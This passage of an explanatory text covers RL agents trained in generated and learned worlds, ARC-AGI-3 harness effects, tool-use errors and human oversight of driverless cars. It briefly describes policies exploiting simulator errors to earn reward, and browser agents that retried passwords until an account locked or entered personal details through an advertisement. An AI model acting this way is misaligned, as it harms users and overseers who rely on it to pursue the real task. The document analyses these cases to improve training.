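CoinRun generates a new map for every level, but the goal is always to reach the coin. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a 3D environment built at DeepMind in which the goal varies as well. Each task combines a world, a game and the policies of any other players. XLand assembles the world from floor tiles and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs around it. It builds each player's goal from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing the opponent, joined by "and" and "or". The agent receives its goal as an input and earns 1 point for every time step in which the goal is met.

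In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. It scored at least one point in 95% of the held-out tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a person. One point is a low bar in a 900-step episode. On a selection of hand-made tasks, the agent earned about 39% of the theoretical maximum.

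The generator could not have produced some of the hand-made tasks. Every generated world had a way up to its higher floors, so the researchers built a world without a ramp. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. In another task, the target lay across a chasm, and the agents fell in and stayed there. No generated world had contained a pit that they couldn't get out of.

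### A teacher that looks for regret

Most tasks drawn at random from a space this large are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. XLand therefore kept adjusting its training tasks to the agent's current ability. When Stooke and colleagues turned off this adjustment, the agent's 10th-percentile score across tasks fell by about 65%.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the approach its general form. In unsupervised environment design, the developer lists the features of a world that may vary, and a program chooses their values to suit the policy in training. Their program, PAIRED, is a teacher that earns reward for finding levels with high regret. The regret defined earlier requires the best possible return on a level, which is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist,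 and uses its return instead:

$$\text{regret}(c) = J_c(\pi^A) - J_c(\pi^P)$$

Here $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's policy and $\pi^P$ is the protagonist's policy, which is the one the developer wants to train. Suppose the teacher tries three junctions, and a successful crossing is worth 1 point.

| Junction | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Blocked on every side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
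| Short gaps in oncoming traffic | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Only the third junction gives the teacher any reward, so the teacher learns to generate more junctions like it. The protagonist practises there and improves to, say, 0.8. Regret falls to 0.1, and the teacher can now get more reward by adding a cyclist. A teacher rewarded simply for making the protagonist fail would choose the blocked junction, where there is nothing to learn.

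Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret finds a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that success always gives a clearly higher reward than failure. Such a policy does not always exist. For example, no single policy gets across the narrow bridge both in towns where the uphill car goes first and in towns where it waits, unless it can tell the towns apart.

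The estimate of regret can also mislead the teacher. If neither agent can solve a level yet, the estimate is zero, and the teacher treats the level as impossible. Luck can also make the estimate too high, because PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. If a coin toss decides whether an agent scores 1 or 0, and each agent gets four attempts, the antagonist scores 1 at least once in 15 out of 16 rounds on average, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The estimated regret then averages about 0.44, although neither agent has anything to learn.

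*No Regrets* (2024) attributes the weak results of several methods in this family to flawed estimates. In a navigation task, agents did better on the hardest levels when the teacher chose levels by "learnability", which favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. A teacher that scored levels by the agent's failure rate did equally well when the researchers removed unsolvable levels beforehand, but otherwise performed poorly because it kept choosing them.

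### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's next agent had to discover some of the rules. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) extended XLand with hidden rules about objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they come close together. The extended version allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks, and the main single-agent experiment drew its tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

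The Adaptive Agent gets several attempts at each task, and each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory. Its weights stay fixed. On 1,000 held-out tasks, more attempts led to higher scores in over 80% of cases. On 30 hand-made tasks, the agent improved about as quickly as human players.

The agent could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Agents trained with up to six attempts per task stopped improving after 13 attempts, while agents trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour. Bauer and colleagues found that demonstrations by people helped on some tasks but could not overcome the limits of the training tasks.

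The choice of tasks mattered here too. Agents did far better when a teacher used a form of regret to choose their tasks than when the tasks were drawn at random. A pool of 25 billion tasks also gave better results than one of 200 million, especially for larger networks.

### A hundred rooms for a robot arm

XLand's cubes and ramps don't look like a kitchen, and writing rules that generate realistic kitchens would take a lot of work. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work with language and image-generation technology. A language model turns an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into a plan of the scene. A generative model then builds the objects and the background, and an ordinary physics engine simulates how everything moves.

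Choi and colleagues generated 100 scenes for a robot arm that has to pick up a named object and place it on another. Their starting policy, pretrained by imitation, succeeded in just under 10% of simulated trials. They trained it further with a variant of PPO on 1 to 50 scenes, then tested it in simulation on those scenes and on 50 others.

| Training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in new scenes |
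|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

The gap in success rate between training scenes and new ones shrank from 41.1 percentage points to 2.6, but about a third of that came from the policy getting worse in its training scenes. Going from 25 to 50 scenes raised success in new scenes by only 0.3 points and lowered it in training scenes by 3.8, so the change in the gap overstates how much this last step helped.

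The decline may be due to less practice in each scene. Every run used the same amount of computing, so a policy trained on 50 scenes practised in each one a fiftieth as much as a policy trained on a single scene. Choi and colleagues suspect that larger training batches would reduce the decline, but did not test this. For a robot that will always work at the same bench, one accurate scene may still be the better choice.

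The new scenes in the table came from the same generator as the training scenes. In scenes with objects made by a different generator, the policy trained on 50 scenes succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 77.9% in the table's new scenes. The pretrained model had scored about the same in both sets, at 10.2% and 9.6%, so the drop probably came more from the unfamiliar objects than from harder scenes.

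Choi and colleagues tested only two policies on a real robot: the pretrained model and one trained on all 100 scenes. Each policy made ten attempts in each of 12 real scenes. The pretrained model succeeded in 21.7% of its attempts and the trained policy in 75%. The trained policy also succeeded in half of its attempts with a screwdriver, an object absent from its generated scenes. This is good evidence that training in generated scenes can help a real robot. It does not show that 100 scenes help more than one, because the policies trained on fewer scenes were tested only in simulation. Running the single-scene policy in the same 12 real scenes would have tested that directly.

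All these tasks involved picking things up and putting them down, mainly because the generator could not reliably make other kinds of objects, such as those with moving parts.

### Training inside a learned world

In the robot study, a physics engine still computed what happened when the gripper closed. A world model learns the physics as well. It predicts the next image from recent images and an action, and repeating this step produces a world that responds to the agent.

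In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely inside such models. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps of play on 200 levels by agents ranging from random to expert. They used the recordings to train a world model and a network that predicts rewards and the end of an episode. The policy then practised in short imagined episodes, each starting from a recorded moment. A teacher algorithm repeatedly selected the starting points where results had most exceeded the agent's predictions.

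On unseen levels of the real games, these agents beat every method that learned directly from the recordings. They averaged 4.99 over the seven games, against 3.97 for the best competing method in each game. But an agent that trained in the same kind of world model without the teacher averaged 4.03, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing where to practise in the learned world.

Some scores are also low. In Heist, the agents averaged 2.91 on unseen levels, below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play on a different sample of levels. In Maze, they scored 5.41, close to the 5.6 in an earlier table for PPO trained in the game itself. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but a learned model of Maze seems to have been a reasonable substitute for the game.

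These imagined levels are only partly new, because every episode begins in one of the 200 recorded levels and continues from there. Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the model's output depends on the variety of the recordings. They suggest that larger models trained on much broader video could generate richer worlds.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced a model of this larger kind on 6 February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports. Waymo adapted it for driving from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments.

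Waymo (2026) describes three ways to control the model. Engineers can type a description, such as snow on a street lined with palm trees; set the road layout, traffic signals and behaviour of other road users; or give the car different driving actions, and the model changes the scene in response. The model can also start from ordinary dashcam footage. It generates what the car's cameras would record and matching data from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

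The main purpose is to prepare the driving software for events that the fleet has rarely or never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry blocking the road the wrong way round, and an elephant. Waymo also wants to rerun real drives with different decisions, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings produce faulty images when the car strays too far from its original route. Waymo does not say in the announcement whether the driving policy learns by reinforcement inside the model or is only tested there.

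Waymo's announcement did not include benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Its videos show that the scenes can look convincing. But scenes used to train a car must also respond correctly to what the car does, and videos chosen for an announcement are little evidence of that.

### Errors that a policy can use

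Every generator can produce only a limited range of worlds, and a learned one is least reliable at the edges of its training data. Genie 3 may have learned from many videos of floods, but a video seldom records how hard the driver braked or how much grip the tyres had, and it contains no lidar data. Waymo later trained the model to produce lidar, but if its cars have never encountered an elephant, the model's lidar image of one is an extrapolation. The rerun drives have a similar weakness, because a recording in which the car gave way doesn't show how the other driver would have reacted if the car had gone first.

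Small errors also build up, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If each step had a 1% chance of introducing a serious error, 80% of 22-step episodes would be free of serious errors, but only 5% of 300-step episodes would be. Güzel and colleagues sampled episode lengths between 5 and 22 steps. Some of the most important skills, such as negotiating a narrow lane, take a long time to play out. Waymo says that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, but that a more efficient version of its model can run them.

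An agent can learn to rely on such errors during training, as with the simulated tyres that never slip. If generated cyclists tend to vanish after passing behind a van, a policy that speeds past vans arrives sooner without hitting anyone in the generated world, so training reinforces the speeding.

A teacher could make this worse. The one in *Imagined Autocurricula* prioritizes situations that turn out better than the agent expected, such as a cyclist vanishing. PAIRED has the same weakness, because an antagonist that exploits a fault in the simulator earns a higher return than the protagonist, and the teacher counts the difference as regret. Güzel and colleagues vary episode length partly to stop agents from exploiting a fixed length, but they do not measure how often their agents exploit the model's mistakes.

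Training several models on the same data can expose errors on which the models disagree, but not errors they share. Developers can also replay the manoeuvres the policy uses most in a conventional physics simulator, where objects such as cyclists don't disappear as they can in a generated world.

### Checking a generated emergency against a real one

A developer could test whether generated emergencies are useful by choosing a kind of event that the fleet has occasionally recorded, such as furniture falling from the vehicle ahead. The developer would remove every such recording from the world model's training data, then start the model a few seconds before each real fall and give it the actions the car took. Because a fall can happen in many ways, the model should generate many versions of each. If it gives a chair a 10% chance of sliding into the next lane, chairs should do so in about a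 tenth of the real recordings.

Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres) without a driver. An event that happens once every 10 million kilometres would appear about 32 times in their logs. That is enough to expose a badly wrong model, but the logs only cover actions the car took. Testing a different action, such as swerving, requires a closed track and soft obstacles such as foam furniture.

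The developer can also use the track to check whether the training works. They would train two policies for the same length of time, one with generated furniture falls and the other with extra ordinary traffic, and test both on the same staged falls. If the generated falls cut the failure rate from 20% to 10%, each policy would need about 200 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Both policies should then repeat their ordinary routes, because the robot arm got worse in familiar scenes as its training covered more scenes.

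## Agents that start from pretrained models

An agent with random initial weights has to learn from reward what a cup is, no matter how many kitchens a program generates. A pretrained model has a head start because it has already learned from broad text, images or video. The robot arm trained in generated scenes started from a pretrained model, and its policy succeeded in just under 10% of trials before any reinforcement learning.

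A success rate of 10% is low but useful, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces. Suppose a task gives a reward after 20 correct actions in a row, each chosen from four options. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion ($4^{20}$) attempts, while one that chooses correctly 80% of the time succeeds about once in 87, so a few hundred attempts should produce some successes to reinforce.

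In *From RL to IRL*, a talk from Amazon's AGI Lab, Mishra (2026) describes the usual way to train language models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm such as PPO updates the weights. This works best where tasks are plentiful, good demonstrations are scarce and success is easy to check. Programming meets all three conditions, and automated tests can check a solution however the model reached it.

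A developer can also describe a new task to a pretrained model in words. For example, they could tell a language model that the uphill car goes first in a particular town, without having to train it on that town's bridges. XLand's agent also received its goal as an input, but only in a fixed vocabulary of relations between objects.

In epistemic POMDP terms, pretraining gives the agent a broader prior. Text and image training data probably include many examples of police officers directing traffic, but the agent still has to recognise one in time and act correctly.

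### Games without instructions

Unfamiliar games test how much pretraining helps an agent. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of such games, in March 2026. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports that on each turn the agent receives one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells, its progress through the levels and a list of available actions. Depending on the game, it can move in a direction, click on a cell, undo a move or use a button specific to that game. Nobody tells the agent what the shapes represent, what the actions do or what completes a level. Later levels keep the same mechanics and add new objects or constraints.

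ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all the games, though not every tester necessarily solved every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

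The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that matches the baseline gets full credit for the level. It gets less if it uses more actions, up to 115% if it uses fewer, and nothing if it does not finish. The scoring that *VISTA* (2026) describes amounts to

$$\text{game score} = \min\left(\frac{\sum_l w_l e_l}{\sum_l w_l},\ \frac{\sum_{l \in C} w_l}{\sum_l w_l}\right)$$

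where $e_l$ is the credit for level $l$, $w_l$ is its weight, which is greater for later levels, and $C$ is the set of completed levels. If three levels had weights of 1, 2 and 3, an agent that matched people on the first two and never finished the third would score 50%. Using fewer actions on the first two would not raise that score, because the second term caps it.

The best AI model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's release, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, and the best score a month later was 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's revised paper. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of managing the model's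 memory.

In the second set-up, at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Keshari's PPO agents were still at chance on new Heist mazes after 25 million steps. But the comparison counts only experience within the game, so it leaves out Astra's pretraining and the years a person has spent handling objects and playing other games.

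Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded the positions of objects and the rules connecting them in its own shorthand, then wrote out sequences of actions to carry out. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it built a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. This was a version of the planning described earlier, using a model of the game that Astra had worked out during play.

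Some of the difficulty for earlier models may have come from vision. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment that rewrote the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Humans had no advantage in number of steps in the text versions. The sample was small, and the conversion was inexact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that low scores on the original games were not due to weak reasoning alone.

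### What the harness keeps

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. A harness also determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations to make room for more.

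| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Even the lowest score with the Provider Adapter is 34 percentage points above the best Standard score. The better runs also cost less: $18,817 for the 99.9% score, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% score.

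OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced one-sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with it.

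An agent that tries a button and forgets what it concluded may test the same idea again, just as Ghosh and colleagues' image classifier kept repeating a wrong label. Astra had the same knowledge of objects and puzzles in both harnesses, but it needed memory to apply that knowledge to a new game.

Which score to use depends on whether the aim is to compare models or to choose a system. ARC Prize defended the common set-up as the fair way to compare models, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. In that set-up, OpenAI's models improved from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. Many news reports instead compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises for mixing the two set-ups. The 99.9% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use a system, because the system they use will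 include its memory. Neither set-up supplies the rules of a game.

By November 2026, systems from several companies had scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list does not give the harness, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result. A model that solves other puzzles well can still do poorly in these games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the interactive games.

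### Can AI beat a new video game?

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* presents an argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues that game-playing systems succeed within narrow limits and fail when the game is new. This argument fits the scores from March much better than those from September. Their criticism of agents trained from scratch still holds, since the results on altered Atari games support it and the ARC-AGI-3 results don't contradict it.

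Their claim that language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games is no longer generally true. They attribute the weakness to training on text instead of sequences of game states and actions. That explanation now looks incomplete at best, although companies publish too little about their training data to show how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games.

Togelius and colleagues also argue that language models depend on elaborate software built for each game, and that performance drops sharply without it. Astra's score did drop sharply when it used the Standard harness instead of the Provider Adapter, but the adapter is general-purpose software, and even the lower score was far above those of earlier models. They are right that planning needs a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games do not provide. Astra could build its own simulations for small,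 deterministic puzzles, but building one for a modern video game is much harder.

Their proposed test is harder than ARC-AGI-3. An AI would have to learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. ARC Prize's testers, by comparison, attempted about nine games in 90 minutes. OpenAI reports a result that comes a little closer to the proposed test: GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But this is a single reported success in a turn-based card game, and the model may have known a lot about the original Slay the Spire. No AI has yet been shown to master a long, fast and wholly unfamiliar game.

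### Acting in 3D and learning from play

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, addresses some of what ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. It combines a Gemini model with training on human play in 3D video games. Given a goal in words, it observes the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that it succeeded roughly twice as often as the first SIMA and made progress in games absent from training, though people still did better. SIMA 2 can also practise without further human demonstrations, using tasks set by Gemini and Gemini's estimates of the reward. DeepMind also used this method in worlds generated by Genie 3.

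The agent works with a short memory because it has to act quickly, and DeepMind lists long tasks and precise control among the agent's weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 tests almost the opposite abilities, since an agent has to discover the goal but has no time limit for thinking. A self-driving car would need to act quickly while also working out what to do.

Training on games may also improve a model's reasoning on other tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by self-play on Kuhn poker, a three-card version of the game. It reported gains of 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning, more than the model gained from imitating 25,000 expert game records. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that a model with seven billion parameters improved at visual mathematics after training on simple games such as Snake, although this training contained no equations or diagrams.

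The comparison with imitation in *SPIRAL* shows that exposure to games does not explain the whole gain. But a higher test score need not mean that the game taught a new skill. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test when training rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29.1 points when training rewarded correct answers. Training probably brought out methods that the model already had. Other model families generally did not benefit from random rewards. To isolate what a game teaches, researchers need to train the same model on the same game for the same time with random rewards, and repeat the test with other model families. Even a clear gain would be in written reasoning, which is quite different from controlling a vehicle.

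### A Chinese request to an English interface

A language model that acts through software also faces a simulation-to-reality gap. Liu and colleagues apply their four-part division to agents that use tools (programs that search a database, book a flight or send a message). The observation gap includes spelling mistakes and requests in other languages. For the action gap, they suggest adding tools with confusingly similar names. Real tools also time out or return incomplete answers, which creates a transition gap. The reward gap arises when training counts correct answers but ignores delays and fees.

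Liu and colleagues' main example is a language mismatch. A user makes a request in Chinese, and the model understands it and picks the right tool, but fills in a value in Chinese where the tool accepts only English. The table gives error rates that they take from a 2026 study of multilingual tool use.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
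| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

GPT-5's error rate doubles in Chinese, and Qwen's rises more than eightfold even though a Chinese company developed it. Every model makes fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese or Hindi. If the errors came from poor understanding of the language, Igbo should have more of them, because it is much rarer online. The pattern is consistent with models copying values from the request. Copying may cause fewer errors in Igbo because it uses the Latin alphabet and its speakers often use English terms.

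This kind of error may be easy to correct. Software could check each value before running the tool and return an error message if a value is invalid. Training on requests in many languages would be a form of domain randomisation, which Liu and colleagues recommend.

These models are older than those that solved ARC-AGI-3, and the figures do not show how often GPT-6 would make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger models close such gaps without specific training. Mishra gives two more recent examples from early training runs of agents that operate a web browser but reports no failure rates.

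Both agents had to enter $1,847.22 in an expense form and submit it. One agent's session had expired, so the website asked for a password. The agent guessed repeatedly until the site locked the account. The other agent clicked "Submit now" in an advertisement next to the form and began entering personal details on another website. The word "Sponsored" was part of an image, so it was missing from the text description of the page that the agent received alongside a screenshot.

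Retrying is sensible in a puzzle, where a wrong guess only uses up one action, but on a login page it can lock the user out. A reward for submitting the form also doesn't account for other actions the agent must avoid along the way. Mishra recommends training agents with expired sessions, pop-ups and misleading buttons, and penalising excessive retries. He also wants agents to return control to the user when they lack authority to continue.

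### From a grid to a street

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that real tasks make the same demands as its games: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Driving makes all of these demands. A system that can infer the rules of an unfamiliar game might also work out what a row of cones means at a junction it has never seen, which older driving policies often could not do. The result for Astra is good evidence that a machine can work out unfamiliar rules.

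Performance on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence about driving because the games wait for the agent's next action, whereas a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres while its agent takes two seconds to decide. Developers could let a large model plan while a smaller, faster policy steers and brakes, but the large model's advice about a junction must still arrive before the car gets there.

The games are also deterministic, so an agent can learn what a button does by testing it once. People are less predictable. If 90% of drivers in a town give way at a certain junction, there is a 35% chance that the next ten will all do so. A car that then assumes everyone gives way has a 10% chance of being wrong about the eleventh driver. ARC Prize says that its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

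A score near 100% also means less on a road. If a car handled 99.9% of junctions correctly and passed 50 a day, it would make a mistake about every 20 days. Some of these mistakes would be harmless, but the others could not be undone.

A pretrained model can learn from text that ice is slippery but still lack information about how much grip a car's tyres have on a particular icy bend. Braking as hard as possible to find out could injure the passengers or the driver behind.

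## Human-machine teaming in driving

A person may know how to handle situations missing from a driving policy's training, which can include a burst water main or a police officer's hand signals. In human-machine teaming, a person and an autonomous system share one task. The table lists four kinds of teaming that matter in driving.

| Arrangement | Who acts | Who watches | When control passes |
|---|---|---|---|
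| Supervised automation | The car | The driver | When the driver notices a problem or the car asks |
| Shared control | The driver and the car together | Both | Continuously, with no handover |
| Remote assistance | The car | The car's own software | When the car asks, and usually only advice passes |
| Learning from intervention | The policy in training | A human trainer | When the trainer takes over, and the correction becomes training data |

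Suppose a car on its own would mishandle a share $p$ of the situations it meets. Someone or something recognises a fraction $d$ of those in advance, and the person then helps correctly and in time with probability $h$. The share that still goes wrong is

$$p\,(1 - dh)$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $h = 0.95$, about 14% of the original failures remain. Even a perfect helper would leave 10%, because those failures go unnoticed. A car without a watching driver therefore has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, and the person it asks for help has to be able to act in time. The formula also assumes that asking for help never makes the car fail in a situation it would have handled alone, which turned out to be false in San Francisco.

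### The driver as supervisor

Most cars with automated steering require the driver to watch the road at all times and correct the car's mistakes, even when the car gives no warning. Some newer systems let the driver look away if they take over when the car signals them to.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they were missing more of the jumps. Good automation makes this worse, because each uneventful hour gives the driver more reason to think watching is unnecessary.

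Drivers also need time to regain control. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published a simulator experiment in which 26 drivers received non-urgent requests to take over from an automated car at 113 km/h. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if busy with another task, and the slowest took 25.7 seconds. At 113 km/h, a car travels 144 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

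In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers needed an average of just under three seconds to take over from an automated system. They responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone. But these studies measured only the time until the driver's first action. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers could need up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

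Crash investigators have seen the same problem on real roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian and gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The car failed to recognise the danger and the operator was not ready to act, so both $d$ and $h$ were close to zero.

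In 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on its review of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. It found that in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to judge, an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard for at least five seconds. That is enough time for most people who are already watching the road to react. The review covers only crashes, so it can't show how many hazards drivers caught.

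Cameras that track the driver's eyes can detect someone looking at a phone, but they are less useful for detecting a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

### Two hands on one wheel

In shared control, the driver never stops driving, so there is no attention to regain. The simplest version blends two steering commands:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{driver}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{car}}$$

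Here $\alpha$ is the driver's share. Blending works if the driver and the car's software are following roughly the same path, but it can fail badly if they aren't. Suppose a branch lies in the road, and the driver steers 6 degrees left while the software steers 6 degrees right. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the car goes straight into the branch, although either plan alone would have avoided it.

Many designs apply a light force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel which way the software would steer and push against it. The driver keeps final control, but the software therefore can't override a driver who insists on the wrong path.

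Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles in supervised automation, so the person drives and the machine monitors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that cars with forward-collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as the same models without them. Sensors are better suited than people to watching for rare events because their performance doesn't decline with boredom. But the system brakes only for the few kinds of danger its designers built it to detect.

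### What remote staff can do

Human help for a driverless taxi has to come over a network. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, replied that its staff can offer only information or advice, and that a lorry will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers. Staff at the robotaxi company Zoox can assess a scene or suggest a path.

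Waymo's staff do everything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way round an obstacle, though the car can reject the suggestion. The company also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which it said it had never used outside training. Tesla gives its staff more authority, allowing them to take direct control at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines. At 50 km/h, a car travels about three and a half metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay matters a great deal for remote driving, but for advice it matters less than the time a person needs to understand the scene, which brings the total to what Waymo calls "a matter of seconds". Either way, remote staff can't prevent an imminent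 collision, and Waymo says that is not their role.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often their cars request help from remote staff. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how frequently staff intervene. Waymo argued in a letter to the senator that the raw number of requests isn't informative, because the car resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. That is a good reason to publish the number of answered requests as well, but not to withhold both figures.

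Waymo's other figures do limit how much help the agents could be giving. About 70 agents were on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Even if the agents never paused, they could give only about one minute of attention for every six miles. At an average of 20 mph, about 1,200 cars would be moving at once, too many for 70 people to be secretly driving. But the published figures don't rule out the agents answering one two-minute request every 11 miles.

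### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of busy staff is the rate of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. If 1,000 cars each make one two-minute request an hour, the staff have 2,000 minutes of work every hour:

$$\frac{1000 \times 2}{60} \approx 33 \text{ people}$$

A company that employed exactly 33 people per shift would soon fall behind, because requests do not arrive evenly. A few extra people are enough to handle ordinary variation. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, the average wait is 2.6 minutes with 34 people on duty and about 3 seconds with 40.

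Forty people are not enough when one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose a power cut makes every car stop and ask for help after every ten minutes of driving. Forty people can finish 20 requests a minute, and it takes only 200 moving cars to generate that many. The fleet settles at 200 cars driving, 40 getting help and 760 standing in the street, each waiting about 38 minutes. Keeping all the cars moving would take at least 167 people, five times the usual number.

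If all 1,000 cars asked for help at the same moment, 40 people would need 50 minutes to answer them. Delays on real streets could be longer than in either calculation, because a stopped car blocks others, which may then ask for help too.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's cars began stopping at junctions and in traffic lanes.

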